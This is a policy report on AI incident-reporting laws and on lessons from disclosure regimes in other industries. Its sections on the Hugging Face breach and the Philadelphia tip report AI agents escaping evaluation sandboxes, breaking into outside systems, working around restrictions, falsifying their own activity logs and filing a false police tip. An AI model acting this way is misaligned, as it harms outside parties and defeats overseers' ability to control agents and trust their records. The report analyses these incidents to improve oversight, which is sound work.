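All three state laws require large developers to cover in their frameworks how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". California requires developers to describe their approach, and New York requires a detailed description. Neither law names a standard developers must follow, so a developer could comply with a short, unambitious answer.

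A testing standard can still become binding if a developer chooses to write into its framework that it follows the standard, because it must then comply with the framework or risk a fine. If the developer later drops the standard in a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a developer has made unpublished changes.

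This arrangement could spread good practice, because readers can compare frameworks and ask why one company follows a standard that another ignores. But it also gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise as little as possible. Which effect is stronger will depend on whether regulators, customers or auditors reward developers that commit to more.

Illinois puts more pressure on developers by requiring audits. Each auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, have access to staff with expertise in frontier model safety, and have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers the rules on frameworks and model reports, but not the separate section on reporting incidents. An auditor would still check whether the developer had followed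 its own procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, because the framework must describe those procedures.

California's Department of Technology must also consider scientific literature and widely accepted standards when it writes its yearly report on updating the law's thresholds. All three states can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state rule if the federal rule is at least as strict, so a federal standard could replace three state forms with one.

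The EU gives developers a stronger reason to follow a standard. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. A developer that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. These bodies are still working on standards for the AI Act, and until a harmonised standard is available, developers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code to show compliance.

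### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during one of its evaluations, AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident was the first prominent test of the new reporting rules.

At a California Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site. His conclusion matches the doubts that Arnold and Llerena (2026) raised in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, after comparing the public facts with each part of the definition.

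The clause on misuse of weights applies only to incidents that cause death or injury. The breach caused neither, so the clause would not apply even if someone had taken a model's weights.

The clause on catastrophic harm comes closer to covering the breach, because the law's list of dangerous conduct includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and a model's escape from its developer's control. But the breach was much too small to qualify, since the known damage was far below $1 billion and nobody was hurt.

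The loss-of-control clause does not apply either, for a similar reason. The agents did things that OpenAI had not intended, but the law counts only a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, not one that causes a company to lose data or rebuild its systems.

The remaining clause, on deception, is the only one that does not require harm. Arnold and Llerena break it into three conditions, all of which must hold. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, done so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and done so in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

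In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every means available to finish the task. By late August, about two weeks after Snow testified, there was stronger evidence of deception. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that had investigated with OpenAI's permission, reported that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs.

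People disagree about how far the law's exception for evaluations extends. *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a report by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The exception covers deception that an evaluation was designed to bring out, such as when testers deliberately give a model a reason to lie. OpenAI was measuring hacking ability in a closed environment, and nothing suggests that it designed the test to make agents deceive their developer or attack an outside company.

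The condition about catastrophic risk is harder to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that most improvements in a model's abilities raise its potential for harm, and that this breach was still far from causing mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. Someone could still argue that a model able to attack a real company without instructions is plainly more dangerous than anyone had assumed. The condition is also difficult to judge without a thorough investigation. Arnold and Llerena point out that a report is meant to provide the information that the law expects the developer to have before deciding whether to report.

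The California State Assembly's staff background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), omits the deception clause and lists only incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

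If Cal OES keeps to its position and OpenAI files no report, the state's first annual summary does not have to mention the best-known AI security incident of 2026. The public knows about it because Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 and OpenAI accepted responsibility five days later. The investigation also depended on OpenAI's consent. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

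OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the event better than any of California's clauses. However, the EU rules would not have given the public much more information. GovAI notes that they do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. OpenAI's public disclosure also came 12 days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, so the episode is weak evidence of how strictly the EU will apply the deadlines.

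### The false tip in Philadelphia

Other developers soon found incidents of their own. On July 30 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during the company's cybersecurity evaluations. Meta also disclosed an incident of unauthorised access. In early September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to an undisclosed incident in May involving a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

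On October 9, Anthropic published a wider review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

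In one case in July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) that the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The state laws would probably not have shortened that delay. The tip injured nobody and caused no catastrophic harm. If Claude deceived anyone, it was the police, and the law covers only deception of the model's own developer. The model also belonged to Haiku, Anthropic's line of smaller models, and the reporting duty would not apply if it took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

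Even with a broader definition, reports could come late and miss the people affected. California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and the EU's deadlines start when it learns that its model was involved, so a developer that fails to notice an incident for two months can still report it on time. Under the state laws, developers report incidents to state officials and have no general duty to tell the person or organisation affected. The Philadelphia police needed to know within hours or days that a tip about a murder was invented, and even a prompt report to an emergency office in Sacramento might not have reached them.

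These incidents are useful evidence for standards, though they caused little harm. Several developers had given agents internet access, or failed to cut it off, and did not immediately notice what the agents did with it. A standard for evaluations could specify how to isolate an agent and how quickly staff must review its actions. A standards committee would want to know about every such failure at every developer, including those that harmed nobody.

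### Should developers have to report near misses?

GovAI makes seven proposals to close these gaps. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Cases that are serious enough, including near misses, would lead to an independent investigation. Developers would also have to keep specified data and make it easier to identify whose agent had acted. In the Hugging Face case, the victim detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

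GovAI also wants governments to pilot safe harbours, similar to aviation's protection for people who report mistakes. At present a developer that discloses an incident may attract scrutiny it would have avoided by keeping quiet. For example, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the OpenAI breach after the company disclosed it. Finally, developers would have to plan how to correct a failure, regulators would check that they had done so, and the lessons would go to the whole industry.

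Cal OES has defended the narrow rule. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to force companies to report every cyber incident. There are good reasons for a limit. If a criminal tricks an AI company's employee into giving up a password, the public would learn nothing about AI from a report. A very broad definition of a near miss could also overwhelm a small office. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest evaluation tasks, and such a definition could require a separate emergency report for each attempt.

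But this defence does not rebut GovAI's main proposals, which concern what AI models do, not every attack on an AI company. A narrower rule could require developers to report any unauthorised or deceptive action a model takes on someone else's system. That would cover the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's three cases and the Philadelphia tip, but not the stolen password or cheating that never left the test environment. Few cases are known from 2026, so reporting them would not have burdened Cal OES or the developers much, although a wider reporting duty would presumably bring more to light.

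Arnold and Llerena suggest other ways to keep the burden down. The existing narrow definition could remain for duties that take a lot of work, while a much wider set of events would need only a brief report. In an emergency, a developer could send a simple notice and supply the details after dealing with the problem. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, with some information anonymised and combined. They would also let agencies refine the definition as they learn which events matter, and demand more information after a serious incident.

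Their unanswered questions about the OpenAI breach show what a fuller report would need to contain. They ask how difficult the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how the agents' safeguards differed from those on public models. They also ask how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took, and whether earlier incidents should have warned the company. California's form would not have required answers to most of these questions even if the breach had met the threshold.

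New York is better placed to collect such information. Its amended law lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. The office may also share summaries of internal-use assessments with other government bodies, while California's provision on sharing with other agencies mentions only incident reports and reports from employees. New York has kept California's narrow definition of an incident, so the office may receive few incident reports unless it uses these powers.

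Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the OpenAI breach. That bill would also have required yearly audits and a way to shut models down. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

### California's next steps and the federal gap

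California began adding to its rules on September 9, 2026, when Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. SB 813 sets criteria for recognising independent organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a state register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date bars unregistered people from doing audits needed to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing.

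The laws could help create auditing standards, since an organisation needs some agreed basis for deciding that a developer has passed. They cover who may check developers, but not which incidents developers must report.

Nine days later the governor signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which cites both attempts to use AI to make biological weapons and AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures. The order told state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a "kill switch" from the vetoed bill, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). On November 18 the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). An executive order cannot change SB 53's definition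 of a critical safety incident, which would take another act of the legislature.

No federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that older laws cover some cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people after certain leaks of personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about safety. But a developer that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear federal duty to tell anyone if there is no data leak, investor impact or harm to consumers.

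Congress is considering several proposals. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors from both parties. The bill takes the main provisions on frontier AI from a 269-page draft circulated earlier, according to the blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Its full title refers to national transparency, independent evaluation and reporting. Another federal bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, which could cover incidents that California's law misses. Senators are considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could seek evidence that developers were taking reasonable precautions.

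A federal law could give every developer the same definition, form and deadline, which would make the reports much easier to compare. It could also weaken the state rules, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A federal law with an equally high reporting threshold could therefore leave the same incidents unreported across the country.

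## Has publishing scores made firms in other industries improve?

Other industries have published scores and failure records for decades, and studies of the effects have found that some firms improved while others improved only their figures. Crash-test ratings for cars have the strongest record, because outside testers measured the cars, carmakers redesigned them, and tougher tests and rules followed. The results are harder to trust where firms measured themselves or could choose which cases counted.

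### The action cycle

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) describes an "action cycle" through which publication is supposed to work. A firm publishes information about its products or conduct. Users, such as customers, investors or neighbours, absorb it and change what they do. The firm notices the change, works out why it happened, and improves.

The cycle can fail at any step. Firms may hide bad results or exploit loopholes, as executives at companies such as Enron did when they moved large expenses off their published balance sheets. Users may not see the information, may not understand it, or may have no alternative. US employers must give workers safety sheets on hazardous chemicals, but workers could understand only about 60 per cent of the content, and even those who understood a sheet might be unable to change jobs.

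If users do react, the firm may misread the reason. A cereal maker might blame falling sales on a rival's advertising when the sugar figure on its label had put shoppers off. Even if a carmaker understands its customers' reaction, it may need three or four years to design a safer model.

Firms and users can also respond in ways that don't serve the policy's purpose. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) therefore calls a policy effective only if the changes in behavior advance that purpose. Nutrition labels, for example, led some dieters to buy food that was low in fat but high in calories.

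*Full Disclosure* covers 18 policies but grades only the eight with a substantial body of research. Fung and colleagues rate three as highly effective: company financial reports, restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles, and data on mortgage lending. They rate nutrition labels, toxic pollution reports and workplace chemical sheets as moderately effective, and hospital safety reports and notices of plant closures as ineffective.

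The economist Clifford Winston reviewed much of the same research in *The Efficacy of Information Policy* (2008) but found no persuasive evidence that any of these policies had worked. On mortgages, Fung and colleagues cite a 94 per cent rise in home-purchase loans to Black borrowers between 1993 and 2000. Winston replies that the gap in home ownership between white and minority families narrowed by only two percentage points between 1989 and 1998, and that other researchers credited lower interest rates and a better economy. The two sides disagree about what would have happened without disclosure, which is hard to establish in most of the cases below.

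| Case | Who measured? | Did conduct change? | Did a binding rule or tougher test follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | The factories | Partly; some reductions were only on paper | Yes, stricter rules on toxic chemicals |
| Restaurant grades | Local inspectors | Probably, but the health benefit is unproven | Nearly 30 other places adopted grades |
| Mine-safety records | Federal inspectors; companies reported injuries | Yes, violations and injuries fell | No clear example; the safety rules came first |
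| Heart surgery report cards | States, using hospitals' records | Yes, for better and worse | No clear example |
| Crash-test ratings | Government and insurers' testers | Yes, carmakers redesigned cars | Yes, both |

In every case except the Toxics Release Inventory, officials or testers had a common way of measuring performance before they published scores. Inspectors had a checklist, and crash testers had a fixed speed and barrier. These cases are therefore better evidence that standards make disclosure useful than that they result from it.

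### The Toxics Release Inventory

US factories that handle more than set amounts of listed toxic chemicals must publish how many pounds of each they release every year. Congress created this register in 1986, after the chemical disaster in Bhopal, India. The factories produce the figures themselves.

Reported releases fell by 37 per cent between 1988 and 1993, but by only 10 per cent over the next five years. As soon as disclosure began, some large companies had promised cuts of up to 90 per cent.

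Investors seem to have noticed the first reports. According to Fung and colleagues, a 1995 study by James Hamilton found that companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the data came out. Those whose pollution had received press coverage lost $6.2 million. However, Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova (1998) found no significant reaction in 1989, but losses in each of the next five years.

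Konar and Cohen (1997) found that 32 of 40 companies with large share-price reactions later cut their releases relative to revenue. The average cut was 1.84 pounds per $1,000 of revenue, compared with 0.17 pounds for other firms, weighted to match their industries. These companies also cut more than the 40 largest polluters. But the firms that surprised investors most may also have had the easiest cuts to make.

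Share prices cannot fully explain the improvement. In The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012), Michael Toffel and Glen Dowell report that after regulators added chemicals to the register, factories owned by private companies, which have no share price to protect, improved more than those owned by publicly traded companies. Factories near their headquarters or sister plants also improved more, perhaps because they had more expertise at hand or a local reputation to protect. These comparisons do not show how much pollution would have fallen without the register.

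The reports also gave managers information they had not been using. Chief executives had to sign them, and some said this made them focus on their company's total toxic pollution for the first time. Officials used the data too. Some had wanted tighter controls on toxic chemicals for more than a decade but lacked reliable figures to support their case. Fung and colleagues report that stricter laws and regulations followed the first disclosures.

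Nobody knows how much of the reported fall was real. Some companies made "paper reductions" by changing definitions or how they estimated their releases. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the measured drops were not always as large as the factories had claimed. For lead and nitric acid, the digits in the reported figures also departed from the pattern that such data normally follow.

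Another weakness was that the register measures releases in pounds, so a pound of a mild irritant counts as much as a pound of a potent poison. Journalists used these weights to name the "worst" polluters, which gave companies a reason to cut their heaviest releases before their most dangerous ones. A count of AI incidents that ignored severity would have the same flaw.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

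In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants post their latest hygiene inspection grade in the window.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, along with sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants. They estimated that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its score, but afterwards a restaurant earned about 5 per cent more revenue with an A than with a B.

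Some cities in the county initially let restaurants choose whether to display the card. Scores there rose by 3.9 per cent, compared with 5.3 per cent where display was compulsory. One economic theory predicts that good performers will disclose voluntarily, which makes people suspicious of those that don't. But Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants in the voluntary cities may have improved because they expected display to become compulsory soon.

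Higher scores could also mean that inspectors had become more lenient. To test this, Jin and Leslie compared hospital admissions for foodborne illnesses in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California and with admissions for other digestive disorders. They found that admissions for foodborne illnesses fell by about 20 per cent. This result became the best-known evidence that a simple public score can improve health, and it helped persuade other cities to copy the scheme.

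*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the result does not hold up. It extended the hospital data from five years to 26. The longer record showed that one of California's largest salmonella outbreaks had hit the south of the state a few years before the grade cards were introduced, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. Applying the original method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading rules, produced the same apparent effect.

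The original method also assumed that food poisoning and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues dropped this assumption and added campylobacter, a common infection that the first study had left out. Using data for 1995 to 1999 that included campylobacter, they estimated the fall due to compulsory cards at about 26 per cent with the original method and about 10 per cent with the corrected one, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

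The cards may still have prevented illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader wrote in an earlier version of their paper that outbreaks make hospital admissions so erratic that better methods could miss even a substantial benefit. They also did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, confirmed that the fall in Los Angeles was pronounced compared with central and northern California, but insignificant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the cards might have prompted improvements in neighbouring counties. This could explain some of the regional drop in 1998, but not the decline that began years earlier.

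Grades can be uninformative even when an outsider awards them. In *Fudging the nudge* (2012), Ho analyzed more than 700,000 restaurant inspections from ten other places. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant received an A. New York's grades varied widely, but a restaurant's score in one year predicted little about its later cleanliness. Ho thinks New York's complicated checklist made it hard for inspectors to score consistently. He found no discernible health benefit from grading there, and it may have taken up a lot of inspectors' time.

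Where people see a score also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study carried out with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, tested hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. In the study, posting the scores reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning about the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive another.

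### Mine-safety records in financial reports

In 2010, a few months after an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. The law required mining companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. US regulators already published these records online, so researchers could study what happens when existing information reaches a new audience.

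*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett, 2017) compared mines owned by these companies with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports. It estimated that the new requirement reduced citations for safety violations by about 11 per cent and injuries by about 13 per cent, but also reduced labour productivity by about 0.9 per cent.

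These results suggest a real change in how the mines worked. Companies report their own injuries and could have left some out, but citations, which federal inspectors issue, also fell. Production slowed too, which better paperwork alone would not have caused. The explosion may have affected large mining companies in other ways, for example by attracting more attention from inspectors, but closer inspection would tend to raise the number of citations.

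The citations were based on safety rules that already existed, so investors could compare mines. AI developers' reports are not yet based on common rules of this kind.

### Hospital report cards

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery. Hospitals supplied the patient records, and the states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were.

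New York's adjusted death rate fell over the first three years, and by 1992 it was the lowest of any state. Patients and insurers did not appear to drive the improvement, since they made little use of the ratings and hospitals that performed better did not gain market share. But hospitals with very poor ratings improved more than those that were only below average.

A surgeon can also lower their death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients with a 2 per cent risk of dying and 10 with a 20 per cent risk. On average, 3.8 of the 100 patients will die. If the state's formula puts the sicker group's risk at only 10 per cent, it will predict 2.8 deaths, and the surgeon will look 36 per cent worse than expected. The surgeon could match the prediction by turning away those ten patients, without becoming more skilful.

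Fung and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania survey about report cards on heart surgeons, in which more than half of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Most cardiologists (87 per cent) said the report cards had little or no influence on where they referred patients.

Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested for this effect using national data on older patients who might need heart surgery, whether or not they received it. The report cards helped match patients to suitable hospitals, but they also led hospitals and surgeons to select healthier patients. Overall, costs rose and health outcomes worsened, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and his co-authors concluded that the report cards had reduced social welfare, at least in the short run.

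Other researchers found lower adjusted death rates between 1994 and 1999 in regions that published results for certain operations, including New York and Pennsylvania. The studies disagree partly because they count different patients. Records of completed operations leave out patients whom surgeons turned away, so death rates calculated from them can improve even if patients as a whole are worse off.

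### Crash-test ratings

The US government has crashed new cars and published the results since the late 1970s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation that car insurers fund, began its own frontal crash ratings in 1995. These ratings come from planned crashes under the same conditions for every model, unlike the accident reports that companies must file on automated vehicles.

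Buyers may not have been the main influence early on. Winston cites a 1992 study arguing that consumers paid little attention to the government's results and relied instead on sources such as trade magazines. He also found no evidence that a later star rating for rollover risk had made sport utility vehicles (SUVs) safer.

Carmakers responded to the insurers' tests. In 2012 the institute added a test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The barrier misses much of the structure that absorbs the force of a crash, and many models that had done well in the older tests did badly in this one. Of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars tested, only three earned a rating of "good" or "acceptable". Manufacturers then strengthened their cars' bodies to improve their ratings.

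Some carmakers strengthened only the driver's side. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tried its small overlap frontal crash on the passenger side in 2016, it chose seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did equally well. The institute then started rating the passenger side too. In 2022 it added a back-seat dummy to its older frontal test because protection in the back had not kept pace with the front.

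Of the five cases, this one comes closest to what supporters of AI transparency hope for. A published score led firms to redesign their products, and further testing showed where they had designed for the score alone. The institute could respond quickly because it set the test and crashed the cars itself. If carmakers had chosen and reported their own tests, they would have had little reason to reveal a weak passenger side.

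The government's rating test was also stricter than the law. For years, a new car legally had to protect its occupants in a frontal crash at 30 miles per hour, while the rating test used 35. In 2000 the government decided to raise the compulsory test with belted dummies to 35, and it phased in the change from 2007. By then, carmakers had spent more than two decades designing for the faster test. The ratings probably made the stricter rule easier to adopt, although the timing does not prove that they caused it.

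Better ratings are also associated with fewer deaths. The institute calculates that the driver of a car rated "good" in its original frontal test is 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than the driver of a car rated "poor". Careful drivers may be more likely to buy highly rated cars, so the car's design may not account for the whole difference.

### The case against mandated disclosure

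The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that rules requiring disclosure usually fail. Lawmakers like these rules because they look cheap and provoke little opposition. But every step needed for them to work is hard: lawmakers must choose the right information, firms must explain it well, and readers must notice it, understand it and use it to make a better decision.

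Readers also receive far more disclosures than they have time to read, including mortgage papers, medical consent forms and website terms. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think simplification helps little, because complicated choices are hard to explain simply and even short notices pile up. Disclosure can also do harm if lawmakers use it instead of stronger rules, or if firms use it to shift responsibility onto customers who never read the warning.

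As Ho and colleagues recount, Ben-Shahar and Schneider called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure" but at first treated restaurant grades as a promising exception. By 2014 they were also sceptical of the reported fall in illness.

They are convincing about ordinary consumers, since few people will read a long system card before asking a chatbot for help. But most of the improvements above did not depend on consumers. Investors reacted to pollution figures, and poorly rated hospitals improved even though patients made little use of the ratings.

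Mortgage data worked in a similar way. Few borrowers looked at them, but community groups used them to build cases against particular banks. Regulators used them when deciding whether to approve mergers, and banks tended to improve their lending before applying to merge. Employers also responded to chemical safety sheets that many of their workers could not understand. In one early survey, 30 per cent of employers said they had switched to safer chemicals.

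Winston's objection is harder to answer, because it applies to these readers too. Firms already have reasons to avoid harm, including lawsuits, insurance costs and damage to their reputation. If a company improves after a disclosure rule takes effect, one of these pressures may be the cause. The mine-safety study deals with this problem better than most, because it compares companies under the rule with others in the same industry. Before-and-after figures, such as the fall in reported toxic releases, cannot separate the effect of disclosure from the effects of these other pressures.

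Even Winston thinks mandated disclosure could work under certain conditions. A fast-food chain that raised doubts about its rivals' hygiene might damage the whole industry and provoke retaliation, so each chain may stay silent even if most would like customers to have the information. Requiring every firm to report in the same credible format removes the risk of going first. AI developers may face a similar problem, but with only a common format, the developer that searches hardest for failures could still look the worst.

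## How have failure reports led to technical rules in other industries?

Pilots, hospitals and programmers see failures that outsiders would not hear about without reports. People in aviation, medical devices and software security have collected such reports for decades and turned some of them into rules, guidance or tests. Aviation reports helped produce a binding rule on what pilots may do in the cockpit. Reports on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids to patients, led to official guidance and factory inspections. Software security reports led to ranked lists of common mistakes and large test suites. These are the closest to AI benchmarks, but using them is mostly voluntary.

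### Aviation's two reporting channels

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, must investigate civil aviation accidents and determine their probable cause. It publishes recommendations but cannot order anyone to follow them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces aviation safety rules.

An investigation starts only after an accident or a serious incident, even if there were earlier warnings. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the pilots and a controller misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but the company had no system for warning other airlines.

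The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to the pilots' association AOPA. The main pilots' union said the reports could not go to the FAA and proposed NASA, which has no power to fine pilots or suspend their licences. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and soon averaged about 400 reports a month. An FAA official had also insisted on strong immunity for people who reported, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from sending reports to NASA instead of the FAA.

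Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else can report to ASRS. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two protections. The FAA will not ask NASA for anything that identifies the people involved, and it will not use the reports to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

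- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

A pilot who mishears an instruction and descends too low can therefore keep flying even if the error shows up on radar, but this protection does not apply if the pilot descended deliberately. NASA also passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

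NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the staff, many of them experienced pilots and controllers, process the reports. Two analysts read each report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event and choose some for detailed coding under a common set of categories. They may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove all identifying details and destroy the original. The coded reports go into a public database.

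If a report describes a hazard that someone could fix, NASA sends an alert to whoever is responsible, but it has no authority to order changes. By the end of 2023 it had received about 2.07 million reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280. Most fixes are small. For example, after an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might not see in bad weather.

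### From distracted pilots to the sterile cockpit rule

The FAA's *Elimination of Duties and Activities of Flight Crewmembers* (1981) shows how ASRS reports contributed to a binding rule. In the late 1970s, airlines expected pilots to do tasks unrelated to flight safety, such as ordering galley supplies by radio and pointing out sights to passengers. Some pilots also chatted while coming in to land.

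FAA staff reviewed 475 examples of cockpit distraction that ASRS had received between July 1976 and March 1980. The error involved an altitude alert in 209 of them and an equipment malfunction in 91. The staff also used NTSB reports on a crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, and a 1978 collision near San Diego. The NTSB had concluded that the San Diego crew's conversation did not cause the collision but did show the danger of chatting during an approach.

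The FAA had already tried to persuade airlines to limit distractions voluntarily. In August 1980 it proposed a rule, citing continuing ASRS reports as evidence that persuasion had not fully worked. Some of the 18 commenters argued that airlines' own procedures were enough. The FAA replied that it could not enforce company policy. Others said the proposed ban, which covered every phase of flight except cruise, was unworkable on short flights, and the FAA narrowed it.

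The final rule, known as the "sterile cockpit" rule, took effect in May 1981. It bans non-essential activities during taxiing, take-off, landing and other flight below 10,000 feet, except cruise flight. Its examples include meals, non-essential conversation and unrelated reading. In 2014 the FAA built on it by banning pilots' personal use of electronic devices (FAA, 2014).

One commenter asked whether the FAA had picked its ASRS reports at random. The FAA listed how many it had reviewed in each category but did not answer that question. A selection of voluntary reports could show that distraction led to many kinds of error at many airlines, although it could not show how often distraction occurred. This evidence was enough to justify a ban that cost the airlines very little.

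### The warnings before the Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Pilots had already reported many close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that one voluntary programme held 85 such reports from February 2020 to October 2024, about 18 a year. Other reporting systems contained more reports of close calls.

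Automatically collected data showed many more encounters. FlightGlobal reports that the NTSB counted 15,214 "close-proximity events" between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 390 a month. These included any time aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, so most were not near-collisions. But on two helicopter routes, aircraft came within 500 feet of each other five to six times a month.

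After a near miss in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or removing the helicopter route on which the 2025 collision took place. The FAA did neither. It also refused to mark danger areas, or "hotspots", on the pilots' chart, saying the term applied to movements on the ground.

The FAA had also built a system to identify risky encounters automatically, which produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the reports as a near midair collision. They had no standard measure of how close was too close, so they could not easily compare airports or track trends at a single airport. An NTSB investigator said that managers had often discouraged reporting because it made the facility look bad, according to the Washington Examiner.

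Helicopters regularly set off collision warnings in airliners, but the helicopters' operators, who could have reduced the risk, were largely unaware of this. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

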